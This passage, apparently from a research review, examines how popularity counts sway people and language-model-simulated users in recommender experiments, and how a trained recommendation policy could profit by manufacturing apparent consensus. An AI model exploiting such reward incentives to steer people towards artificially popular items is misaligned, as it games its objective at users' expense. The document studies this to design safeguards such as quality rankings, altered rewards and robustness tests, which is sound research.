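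Rentals of both promoted and demoted films returned to their expected levels in about four weeks. The company undid its swaps at the end of each false week, so the four weeks measure how long the effects lasted after the false information was gone. The experiment could not show how long a false count would last if the company left it in place.

A single false vote, the smallest intervention, had the longest-lasting effect. In the comment experiment mentioned earlier, from *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some comments on a news site one false up-vote, others one false down-vote and the rest neither. The experiment ran for five months, according to MIT News. The false up-vote made positive ratings 32 percent more likely. According to a summary by Godinho de Matos and colleagues, ratings were still 25 percent higher on average after five months.

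Readers did correct the false down-votes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that comments that started with one attracted more down-votes than untouched comments, but even more up-votes. The net effect was not significant. People may find it more natural to up-vote an undervalued comment than to down-vote an overvalued one.

A cumulative rating includes every vote, even those from people who saw the comment in its first hour, so a higher total after five months does not mean that the false vote was still influencing readers. Muchnik and colleagues found that the positive herding accumulated, but the final advantage was modest. A comment rated 25 percent higher than an identical one has 56 percent of their combined rating.

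### What helps people correct a false count

False popularity is easiest to correct when people can judge an item before taking the action that raises its count. A MusicLab visitor could hear a bad song and decline to download it. The video customers had to pay before watching. There, a swap increased the two films' combined revenue by about 23 percent but reduced likes per rental by about 16 percent. False popularity lowered downloads in MusicLab and raised sales in the video market, as the two-step and one-step models, respectively, would predict.

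The video service could still detect the mistake because it ranked films by likes, which people mostly gave after watching. If it had ranked them by rentals, customers who regretted their choice would have helped keep the film near the top. A policy has the same problem when a simulated user clicks on a title but never reports whether the item was any good.

Knowledge from outside the platform can also protect people from false popularity. In the video experiment, the effect of a film moving up or down a place was 84 percent smaller for the best-known quarter of films, measured by number of ratings on the film website IMDb. Customers had probably heard about these films elsewhere. Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that this outside knowledge may explain why false popularity faded faster in the video experiment than in experiments with obscure songs, though they note that paying for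 the films may also have made customers more careful.

In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, enough time to try all ten songs on offer. The songs were American hits from 1968 that few of them knew. Participants took about 17 minutes on average, and each could buy up to two songs with 1.98 euros provided by the researchers. Neither star ratings nor download counts significantly changed any song's share of purchases.

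This result is weaker evidence against social influence than it seems. The ratings and counts came from the real choices of a control group, so they did not promote songs that people disliked. They also stayed fixed during the experiment, so an early lead could not grow or fade. And the groups were so small that a song with 10 percent of purchases would have had to gain or lose about 6 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant.

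Position had a clearer effect. When the researchers put the songs in a scrolling list, with the control group's favourites first, the top two accounted for 45 percent of purchases. Position also mattered in the video experiment. Among subscribers who could see the likes, moving a video up one place on the menu added about 2 rentals a week, while moving it from the general catalogue onto the menu added about 27. A policy that controls exposure can therefore keep an item popular after its count has stopped influencing people.

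### What a head start is worth

Simulated users who never correct themselves make a false lead look far more valuable than it is. In the earlier example, 15 percent of people would choose an item independently. Here, the alternative is to choose nothing. The policy first shows the item to people who are especially likely to want it, and 95 of the first 100 accept. Ordinary users then see that acceptance rate, which changes as they choose. The table shows how many more clicks the item gets from ordinary users than it would at its natural rate of 15 percent.

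| Weight on popularity (w) | Extra clicks from the next 1,000 users | Extra clicks from the next 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84 | 239 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 724 |
| 0.8 | 465 | 3,130 |
| 1 (no correction) | 800 | 8,000 |

The first 100 people in van de Rijt's main condition behaved roughly as if w were 0.3. If that is the right value for real users, a simulator with w at 1 overstates the gain about tenfold over 1,000 users and more than thirtyfold over 10,000. The error grows with the number of users because the simulated lead never fades, as it soon would among real people.

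Training a policy to plan further ahead therefore makes the problem worse. Suppose the policy has to give up 500 clicks elsewhere to create this head start. In the simulator, it recovers them within the next 1,000 users and gains 300 more. With w at 0.3, it would recover only 84 clicks from the same number of people, and would still be 261 short after 10,000 people.

Even if a simulator corrected false popularity realistically, it would still reward some seeding, because the head start earns extra clicks whenever w is above zero. The revenue from the swapped films suggests that even a short-lived false signal can be profitable, especially when the reward arrives before people find out whether they like what they chose.

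## Do users simulated by language models follow the crowd as people do?

In a formula-based simulation, a single number such as w sets how closely users follow the crowd, and the developer can inspect and change it. When a language model plays the user, the developer describes a person and a slate in words and takes the model's reply as the choice, so there is no such number to inspect or change.

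Users simulated by language models are becoming more common. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on recommenders that involve language-model agents. Its figures imply about 4 papers on user simulators in 2024 and about 23 in 2025.

### A user made of text

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Agent4Rec, a simulator with 1,000 users based on real people's film ratings. ChatGPT summarises each person's tastes from 25 films they have watched. The summary goes into a prompt with a description of the person's habits and a record of the simulation so far, including how satisfied and tired the user is supposed to be. A recommender then shows four films per page. The model selects films to watch, rates them, and either continues to the next page or leaves. Each user sees at most five pages.

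*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes RecLoop, a newer simulator that adds retraining. A language model writes a first-person profile from each customer's purchase history. In each cycle, the model picks one item from that customer's recommended list and gives a reason, and the recommender then retrains on everyone's picks. The simulation ran for 15 cycles, with 5,000 users in one product category and 20,000 in another. As in the MusicLab model, simulated users must always pick something, so RecLoop cannot show whether popularity attracts extra clicks.

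Simulated users that can refuse an item often don't refuse enough. Zhang and colleagues showed each simulated user 20 films, some of which the real person it was modeled on had watched, and asked which ones it would choose. Their reported accuracy implies that the simulated users accepted about 11 films when the person had watched 10 of the 20, and still accepted about 9 when the person had watched only 2.

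### Popularity without a popularity term

The most direct way to show popularity to a simulated user is to print a count beside each item in the prompt. The developer chooses the count, but its effect depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

A developer can also write a tendency to conform into the user's description. Agent4Rec measures conformity as the average squared difference between a person's ratings and each film's average rating, so a lower score means more conformity. Someone who gives 5, 2 and 4 stars to films that average 4, 3 and 4 scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Zhang and colleagues sort users into three levels of conformity and give everyone at the same level the same description.

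This score measures agreement about films people have already watched, not the influence of popularity on their choice of films. A person who watches only hits but dislikes half of them would count as a nonconformist, and someone with ordinary tastes would count as a conformist even if they had never seen anyone else's rating.

A written trait can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Kim, Kang and colleagues studied a trait that sets how long a simulated user keeps browsing in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026). Making users more active also made them accept items that did not match their tastes, and their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed. A conformity trait could cause similar problems, so a developer would need to check that it changes only the response to popularity.

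Popularity effects can also come from what the model learned in training. Agent4Rec's simulated users gave fewer one- and two-star ratings than real people do. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned which films are bad, so its users avoid them. They also removed any film whose genre the model got wrong, to limit the simulation to films it had learned about. This probably removed more obscure films than famous ones.

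*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) tested language models as recommenders and found that they did better on popular items. In one set of results, less popular items made up 40.0 percent of the wrong answers but 15.4 percent of the correct ones. In another, the gap was smaller, at 44.5 and 38.6 percent.

Hiding the counts does not remove the model's bias towards famous titles, because the model still recognises them. This bias rewards a policy for showing items that are already famous, but the policy cannot make an item more famous in the model's training data. A policy can be rewarded for building up an item's popularity only through a signal that changes during the simulation, such as a count.

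### MusicLab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt MusicLab with 168,480 users, or agents, simulated by 13 language models to test how the agents responded to changing counts. A music generator produced 48 new songs, so no model could have learned about them in training. Each agent had an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and said yes or no to recommending each song. Every "yes" added one to the song's count.

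Each model had its own 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts with the songs in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, agents saw the most-recommended songs first and were told this in the prompt. In both kinds of influence world, agents saw the counts when they picked titles and again when they judged the lyrics. The researchers compared these two kinds of world with MusicLab's grid and list experiments.

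Their main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the songs' shares in an influence world with their shares in the independent world:

divergence = sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all songs i

Here pᵢ is song i's share with influence and qᵢ is its share without influence. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

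These multiples make the difference sound larger than it is, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in shares. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations without influence. A shift to 60 and 40 percent gives a divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 80 and 20 percent gives 0.193. The second shift is only three times as large as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

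The models also differed widely from one another. Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Combined with the overall averages, these ratios imply that the reasoning models diverged about five times as far as people under weak influence but less than twice as far under strong influence. GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far.

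| Measure | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in inequality (Gini), weak influence | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Rise in inequality (Gini), strong influence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Unpredictability, strong influence | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Correlation with independent shares, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with independent shares, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

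By most of these measures, the reasoning models followed the crowd about as much as people did, or less, while the other models followed it much more. Under strong influence, making one world match another would require moving about 70 percent of the other models' recommendations to different songs, compared with 37 percent for the reasoning models and 30 percent for people. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people.

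The models' choices were more concentrated than people's even without counts, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19. Agents with different ages and favourite genres were still copies of one model and tended to like the same songs.

### Do more capable models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Higher-scoring models were also less unpredictable relative to their own independent worlds. If this trend continues, newer models should herd less.

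These correlations cannot show whether reasoning itself helps, because the reasoning models also scored higher on the index, with an average of 32 compared with 11 for the others. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model that scored 19, diverged more under strong influence than the other four reasoning models.

*Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison by running Claude 3.7 with and without its reasoning mode. Claims that a product was popular raised its chance of being recommended in both modes. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones were not clearly more resistant to these claims. But the experiment used a fixed claim in a product description, so it does not show how reasoning would affect a simulated crowd when popularity counts change with every choice.

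A simulation may need millions of replies, which makes small, cheap models attractive. Agent4Rec used GPT-3.5, and some 2026 simulators use models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Developers may therefore end up using the models that herd most.

### Crowds that don't correct themselves

Human crowds in MusicLab usually corrected misleading early leads. When Hashemi and colleagues applied the same test to language models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models herded less but also did not reliably correct themselves.

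Early choices often determined the later ones. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, the shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with the shares among all later agents, while the final shares correlated at only 0.118 with the independent ones. Among people in the grid experiment, the shares among the first 30 visitors correlated much less with later shares (0.32) than the independent shares did with the final ones (0.74).

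Part of this difference comes from the amount of data. Thirty agents can make up to 120 recommendations, whereas 30 MusicLab visitors made roughly 40 downloads, too few to give a clear ranking of 48 songs. But the amount of data does not explain why the models' later choices did not move back towards their independent ones.

A study by Qu, Fu and Hu, summarised by Hashemi and colleagues, offers one possible explanation. Agreement among other agents on a wrong answer misled models more often than agreement on a right answer corrected them. If the same is true of songs, a misleading count would do more harm than an accurate count could repair.

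Each world had only 720 agents, so correction might have appeared in a longer run, as it did among people in van de Rijt's experiment with invented choices.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Several features of the language-model experiment probably exaggerate the difference. MusicLab visitors heard the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics, so they had more reason to rely on the counts. The agents also recommended songs to others instead of choosing for themselves, which makes the counts more relevant, as with Hogg and Lerman's science stories.

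When Hashemi and colleagues raised the fixed number of songs from four to 12, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, which is still about two and a half times the human level. Making the models' replies less random did not weaken herding.

Using a single model in each population may also exaggerate herding. If counts easily sway that model, they sway every agent, and no agent is left to break the pattern. A population that mixed several models might correct itself more often, but the experiment did not test this.

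Position bias works in the other direction. Some of the human herding in MusicLab's list experiment came from the songs' positions in the list. But in the independent worlds, most models picked titles almost evenly from all parts of the list, so they were probably responding mostly to the counts. The weak-influence comparison avoids most of this problem because the order was random for both people and models, although people saw a grid and the models saw a list. The models differed most from people in this comparison.

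No group of people has done the same task with the same lyrics, so the ninefold difference is not a reliable estimate of how much more strongly language models respond to counts than people do. The differences between models are more reliable because all 13 had the same songs and instructions.

### Counts on a feed and claims in a shop

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated a social network modelled on the Chinese site Weibo. A small language model (8 billion parameters) played 558 users. Each user saw 7 to 33 posts at a time, along with each post's current like and share counts, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

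Posts with higher counts were far more likely to get a response. In the simplest condition, a one-point rise in the researchers' logarithmic measure of popularity went with about 100 times the odds of a response. The counts may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers did not set them at random. As in a click log, the popular posts may have been more interesting.

The prompt strongly affected how simulated users responded to popularity. Some were told in their prompts that people on the site mostly like posts, some that people mostly repost them, and some neither. Neither message mentioned following popular posts. With the longest feed, the coefficient on popularity was 3.8 without a message, 2.9 with the message about liking and 8.0 with the message about reposting. A developer could therefore change the strength of social influence considerably by adding a sentence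 on another subject.

In experiments by Filandrianos and colleagues, the language model is the recommender instead of the user. It sees ten products and suggests some to a shopper. Marketing experts added a sentence to one product's description at a time, such as a claim that it was the most popular choice. For coffee machines, this raised the chance of a recommendation by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. These averages include only products with a statistically significant change, which makes the effect look larger. The effect was weaker with real Amazon descriptions, which are longer and often already contain sales language.

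Telling the model to focus on product features did not reliably remove the effect. Newer models have similar weaknesses. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that popularity claims were among the cues that made models worse at choosing between academic papers, though claims about prestigious authors worsened their choices the most.

Marketers describe products as scarce or exclusive to attract people, but these claims made the models recommend the products less often. A model can therefore exaggerate one human tendency and reverse another. Even if it responds to popularity in roughly the right direction, we can infer little from that about how it responds to other cues.

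### Can a better prompt fix it?

Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, try to correct two common faults. Simulated users mention famous films too often, and they accept most recommendations, while real people reject nearly half. Over three rounds, a language model judges the simulated users' replies and suggests changes to the prompt. The method rewards variety in genre, period and region, and penalises too many films from a well-known list of the 250 best. To stop the simulated users from becoming unrealistically varied, it also penalises differences from real people in either direction.

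Nair and colleagues report that the resulting users behaved more like people than users simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the human targets came from only ten Amazon customers. One of the measures, the correlation between acceptance rates and human ratings, cannot detect general over-acceptance, because it would stay the same if the simulated users accepted every film 20 percentage points more often.

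Better descriptions of individual users may also help. Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, generate three descriptions of each person from past behaviour and merge them. They then change one trait at a time and check whether the simulated user's decision changes. They report that the resulting users are less affected by an item's popularity and position. The same check could show whether including a conformity trait in the description affects a simulated user's choices.

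These methods address simulated users' general preference for famous items and their tendency to say yes. They don't ensure that the users will respond realistically to a count that rises during the simulation. A developer could remove every unnecessary mention of a famous film and still have simulated users who follow a misleading count.

Fixing over-acceptance could make the counts more rewarding to exploit. Suppose a high count triples the odds that a user accepts an item. If users already accept 95 percent of items, the high count raises the acceptance rate to 98 percent, a gain of only 3 points. If a better prompt first lowers the acceptance rate to a more realistic 50 percent, the same count raises it to 75 percent, a gain of 25 points.

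### What a policy would learn from them

If simulated users respond to popularity counts more strongly than people do, a policy trained on them can learn to recommend the wrong item. Suppose 30 percent of users click a well-matched item, and 20 percent would click a popular but less suitable item if its count were hidden. If showing the count multiplies the odds of a click by 1.5 among real people, 27 percent of them click the popular item, and the policy should show the better match. If it multiplies the odds by 3 among simulated users, 43 percent of them click the popular item, so the policy learns to recommend it over the better match.

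Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PUB*, found a bias toward popular items when they used simulated shoppers to compare recommenders. A recommender that suggests the most popular items scored better on the simulated data than on real data, while four that learn from patterns shared between customers generally scored worse. The researchers attribute this to their method for describing users, which linked personality to a preference for popular items. They did not train a policy on these shoppers, but training one would have favoured popular items for the same reason.

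Retraining a recommender can add to popularity bias even if users never see a popularity count. In RecLoop, recommenders narrowed their recommendations more when they represented items by codes based on customers' shared behaviour than when the codes were based on the items' descriptions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the behavioural codes carry popularity bias.

A model that matches people's overall results can still have this problem. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did under strong influence, but people also responded to an item's position on the page, which has little effect on most of the models. If GPT-5 reached the same result mainly by following the counts, a policy trained on it would learn to raise an item's count even when moving the item up the page would work better on real people.

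## What would stop a policy from profiting from popularity it created?

One safeguard is to rank items by a measure that extra exposure does not raise, such as a song's quality, defined as the chance that someone who tries the song downloads it. If a music site shows a song to 1,000 more people and they download it at the same rate as earlier listeners, its download count rises but its quality stays the same. A policy that ranks by quality therefore cannot move a song up the list just by showing it to more people.

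### Ranking by quality

*Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2016) proves that, in the MusicLab model, expected downloads per play never fall over time if a site ranks songs by quality and shows their download counts. The performance ranking described earlier has the same guarantee, but it requires estimates of each song's appeal and each position's visibility, while the quality ranking needs only the order of the songs' qualities. Sorting by downloads has no such guarantee, because an early lead for a poor song can send later visitors to it.

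The quality ranking still gains from popularity, but by making the better items popular. In an example from Van Hentenryck and colleagues, the best of three products has a quality of 0.8 but very little appeal. A policy that maximises expected purchases from the next visitor puts the second-best product on top, because people are more likely to try it. This yields 0.463 expected purchases from the first visitor, against 0.458 for the quality ranking. But over two visitors, the quality ranking yields 0.975 and the other policy 0.946. The quality ranking is more likely to sell the best product to the first visitor, and that sale makes the second visitor much more likely to try that product.

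A real site has to estimate quality. In their simulations, Van Hentenryck and colleagues start with ten trial plays of each song by people who see no counts, and then add the results of later plays:

estimated quality = (trial downloads + later downloads) / (trial plays + later plays)

A song with 4 downloads from 10 trial plays and 50 from the next 90 has an estimated quality of 0.54. After only ten trial plays, a song with a true quality of 0.6 has about a 5 percent chance of having three downloads or fewer, which could put it well down the list. It can recover if people still try songs near the bottom. They do in this model, where the top position is only about four times as visible as the least visible one. Recovery would take much longer on a site where hardly anyone scrolls down.

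The main drawback is that a single item still takes the whole market in the long run. This is the best outcome in a model where every user has the same chance of liking a given song, but not when tastes differ. Suppose 60 percent of visitors download song A after 60 percent of plays and song B after 10 percent. The other 40 percent download A after 10 percent of plays and B after 70 percent. A's average quality is 0.40 and B's is 0.34, so A takes the market and 40 percent of plays lead to a download. If everyone played the song that suited them better, 64 percent would.

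### A test with science stories

The 2017 science-story experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues, described earlier, tested the quality ranking on people. Each participant read one story, and a story's quality was the fraction of its readers who recommended it. The experiment compared four ways of displaying the ten stories, with four separate worlds for each. Two of the displays had a bar beside each story showing its recommendations as a proportion of those for the most recommended story.

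| Order of stories | Popularity bars | Average share of the top story | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the site sorted by popularity, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were low quality. When it sorted by quality and showed the bars, two stories of similar quality won two worlds each, which helps explain why outcomes were more predictable than under the popularity ranking (p < 0.01). As the model predicts, the quality ranking changed which stories became hits but did not prevent hits.

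The p-value overstates the evidence for greater predictability. Each world had only about 100 people, who made roughly 30 to 50 recommendations between them. The test compared six pairs of worlds under one policy with six pairs under another and treated the pairs as independent, although each policy's six pairs came from only four worlds.

A more serious problem is that all the worlds sorted by quality used the same order, which the researchers estimated from all 16 worlds together. A real platform has only one world to estimate from, as Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge. To reliably tell a story with a quality of 50 percent from one with a quality of 45 percent, it would need about 1,500 readers of each, and some of those readers would have to come from outside the story's natural audience.

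Under the quality ranking, unpredictability was not significantly higher with the bars than without them. This does not show that the bars were harmless, because by the researchers' calculation, detecting a difference of the size they saw would take about 50 worlds per policy.

### Changing the reward

A developer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning can instead change the reward. The reward could be the chosen item's estimated quality for that user, or the developer could reward only choices the user would have made with the popularity count hidden. A simulator can easily calculate the second reward by having simulated users choose with the popularity term on, then running the same choice model with the term off.

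The table compares these rewards in two earlier examples. The first is the market where half of visitors prefer item A and half prefer B, with J at 2. For this example, the table gives the average reward per visit. In the second, two visitors choose between equally good items, each worth 0.5 to anyone who accepts it, and the table gives the total reward.

| Reward | Two tastes: personalise | Two tastes: show everyone A | Equal items: show both | Equal items: repeat one |
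|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Quality for the user | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Clicks expected with the count hidden | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rewarding quality stops the policy from sacrificing the visitors who prefer B. But the policy still gains from building up one item's count when the items are equally good, because a popular item is accepted more often and each acceptance earns the same reward. This is reasonable if people really benefit from accepting more often. If the simulator exaggerates the effect of popularity, the policy will optimize for a benefit that doesn't exist.

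The hidden-count reward removes the incentive in both examples, but it also leaves out useful information that counts can carry. A good song with a dull title would get few plays without a count, so the policy would receive little reward for showing it. The reward also omits the pleasure of sharing a hit with other people.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) suggests a compromise. It uses the term "delicate" for parts of an agent's environment that the agent should not use as a means to an end, such as people's preferences, and trains the agent only on effects of its actions that do not pass through those parts. A developer could treat the popularity count as delicate by having the simulator keep a second set of counts from a reference policy, such as one that shows random slates. The trained policy would be rewarded for the clicks that users would give if they saw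 those reference counts. Users' choices could then still reflect information from other people, but the policy could not raise its reward by changing the counts. It might still create a hit as a side effect, because the method removes the incentive to influence the count but does not require the count to stay the same.

### What the rewards need from real people

To reward a policy for quality, a platform has to measure something that happens after the choice, such as whether the user finished a film, played a song again or gave it a good rating. To reward a policy for the choices users would make if popularity counts were hidden, the platform has to hide the counts from a random group of visitors and vary their slates enough to predict what other visitors would have chosen without counts.

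Both approaches become less reliable if popularity also changes how satisfied people say they are. Suppose the effect Hogg and Lerman found raises the share of readers who recommend a popular story, A, from 50 percent without counts to 66 percent with them, while 60 percent of readers recommend an obscure story, B. A policy that earns a reward for each recommendation will favour A, and the extra exposure will help keep A's count high. The quality ranking would also wrongly favour A.

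The platform could use only recommendations from readers who saw no counts, which would put B ahead by 60 percent to 50. But if people enjoyed A more because others were reading it, this would discard a real benefit. The platform cannot tell from a rating whether someone enjoyed a story more or deferred to the crowd. Rewarding clicks from readers who saw no counts avoids this problem but ignores satisfaction, so the policy could gain by promoting catchy titles that disappoint people.

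Abeliuk and colleagues found no detectable effect of position or of the display policy on whether people recommended a story after reading it. However, each story had on average only about 40 readers under each policy, so the experiment would usually have missed an effect as large as the one Hogg and Lerman found.

### Testing a trained policy

Any of these rewards can rest on a bad estimate, so a developer also needs to check what the policy has learned. One test is to freeze the trained policy and run it on simulated users with the popularity term turned off, then weakened, then changed to another form. Turning the term off will lower the click rate of almost any policy, so a drop means little unless it is compared with the results of a benchmark policy trained without the term.

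Changing the formula for social influence matters because a policy can look safe under one formula and unsafe under another. Van Hentenryck and colleagues point out that the best item eventually wins under their choice model, but that any item can win under the logit model of Ceyhan and colleagues if influence is strong enough.

Another test is to rerun the same market many times, changing only the chance events. If different items win, the policy is amplifying luck. Even if the same items keep winning, the policy might just be promoting whichever item comes first in the catalogue. Shuffling the catalogue and swapping the items' starting counts between runs would expose this.

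The developer can also let the simulated users choose from the whole catalogue with the counts hidden, and compare those choices with the policy's slates. If many users in this test choose an item that the policy rarely shows them, the agreement in the final counts comes largely from the policy.

Suppose a developer applies these tests to a policy trained on the market with two tastes, with J at 2. The benchmark shows each visitor the item they prefer. These are the long-run click rates:

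| Simulated users | Trained policy | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| J = 2, as in training | 87% | 82% |
| J = 1 | 72% | 73% |
| No popularity term | 50% | 62% |
| Popularity based on counts, adding at most 2 | 87% | 92% |

The trained policy has an advantage only under the conditions it was trained on. In the last row, both items can reach the ceiling, so concentrating on one no longer helps. The policy's advantage therefore depends on the formula as well as the strength of influence.

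The developer then reruns the market 20 times from an even start. A wins 11 times and B wins 9 times, so 99 of the 190 pairs of runs have different winners. Since the winner takes nearly the whole market each time, unpredictability is about 0.52, compared with almost zero for the benchmark. In every run, half the visitors never see the item they would have chosen if the counts had been hidden.

These results indicate that the policy created apparent consensus. If it had found an item that nearly everyone liked better, it would at least match the benchmark with the popularity term off, the same item would win almost every run, and most users would choose it independently. If A had won all 20 runs, the market would have looked perfectly predictable, but the click rates and the comparison with independent choices would still have revealed the problem.

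These tests also use simulated users, so they cannot show how real people will respond, but they can show which assumptions the policy depends on and therefore what the developer should measure in a trial with real people.

### Hiding or compressing the counts

A platform can also hide the counts from users. A policy can then no longer attract clicks by raising them, and the developer can train it on simulated users without a popularity term. Position bias remains, however. In the science-story experiment, the top story received 27 percent of recommendations under the quality ranking without bars, compared with 19 percent in random order.

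Compressing the counts, for example by showing the square root of purchases, keeps some of their information and, in theory, removes the lasting effect of early luck. The theoretical loss in purchases is small. With two equally visible items of qualities 0.6 and 0.5, about 55 percent of trials eventually lead to a purchase, compared with 60 percent if the better item takes the whole market. This loss might never appear on a real site, because the better item would take over so slowly.

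The larger uncertainty is whether people would respond to the compressed popularity number they see or mentally convert it back to the original. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* supports its theory with simulations rather than experiments on people, so it does not test this.

Displays of relative popularity can exaggerate the importance of early luck. With the bars that Abeliuk and colleagues used, a story with two recommendations and a rival with one look the same as stories with 200 and 100. The first story to get a recommendation has a full bar while all the others have empty ones. In two of the four worlds sorted by popularity, that first story won. A platform could reduce this effect by hiding the bars until enough people have chosen independently.

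It could also display the fraction of people who recommended an item after trying it. Unlike a count, this fraction would not automatically rise when more people were shown the item. The 2017 experiment used the fraction to order the stories but never displayed it, so it does not show how readers would react to seeing it. The fraction could also become misleading if seeing a high one made people more likely to recommend the item.

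### Do rules on fake popularity apply?

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect on 21 October 2024, bans several kinds of false popularity. Businesses may not write, sell or buy reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. The rule also bans selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, views, plays and likes, when people use them to misrepresent their influence for commercial purposes. This second ban applies only if the seller or buyer knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake.

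An indicator is fake if it comes from bots, invented or hijacked accounts, or accounts that use someone's personal information without consent, or if it otherwise does not reflect a real person's or organisation's activity. A song's plays reflect real activity if real people chose to play it, even if they chose it because a recommender put it at the top of the page. The ban therefore does not appear to cover real counts that a policy raised through ranking.

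Similarly, the FTC says that if an influencer recommends another account and some followers then follow it, those new followers are not fake. One consumer group wanted the ban to cover engagement that businesses bought from real people, unless the payment could be disclosed. The agency declined, saying that such engagement is not always deceptive and was beyond the scope of the rule.

The rule also treats the order of reviews differently from their removal. In guidance for businesses, FTC staff say that putting five-star reviews first does not count as suppressing the others. But making negative reviews hard to find could still violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A similar argument might apply to a platform that showed everyone the same song and then advertised it as the listeners' favourite, but neither the rule nor the guidance discusses this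 case.

Invented popularity carries more legal risk. A company that buys bot plays to make an artist look popular could violate the FTC's fake review rule. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The rule's ban on fake social media indicators may not cover a false sales figure that a policy writes into a product description, because a sales figure is not clearly a measure of social media influence. The general ban on deceptive practices could still apply.
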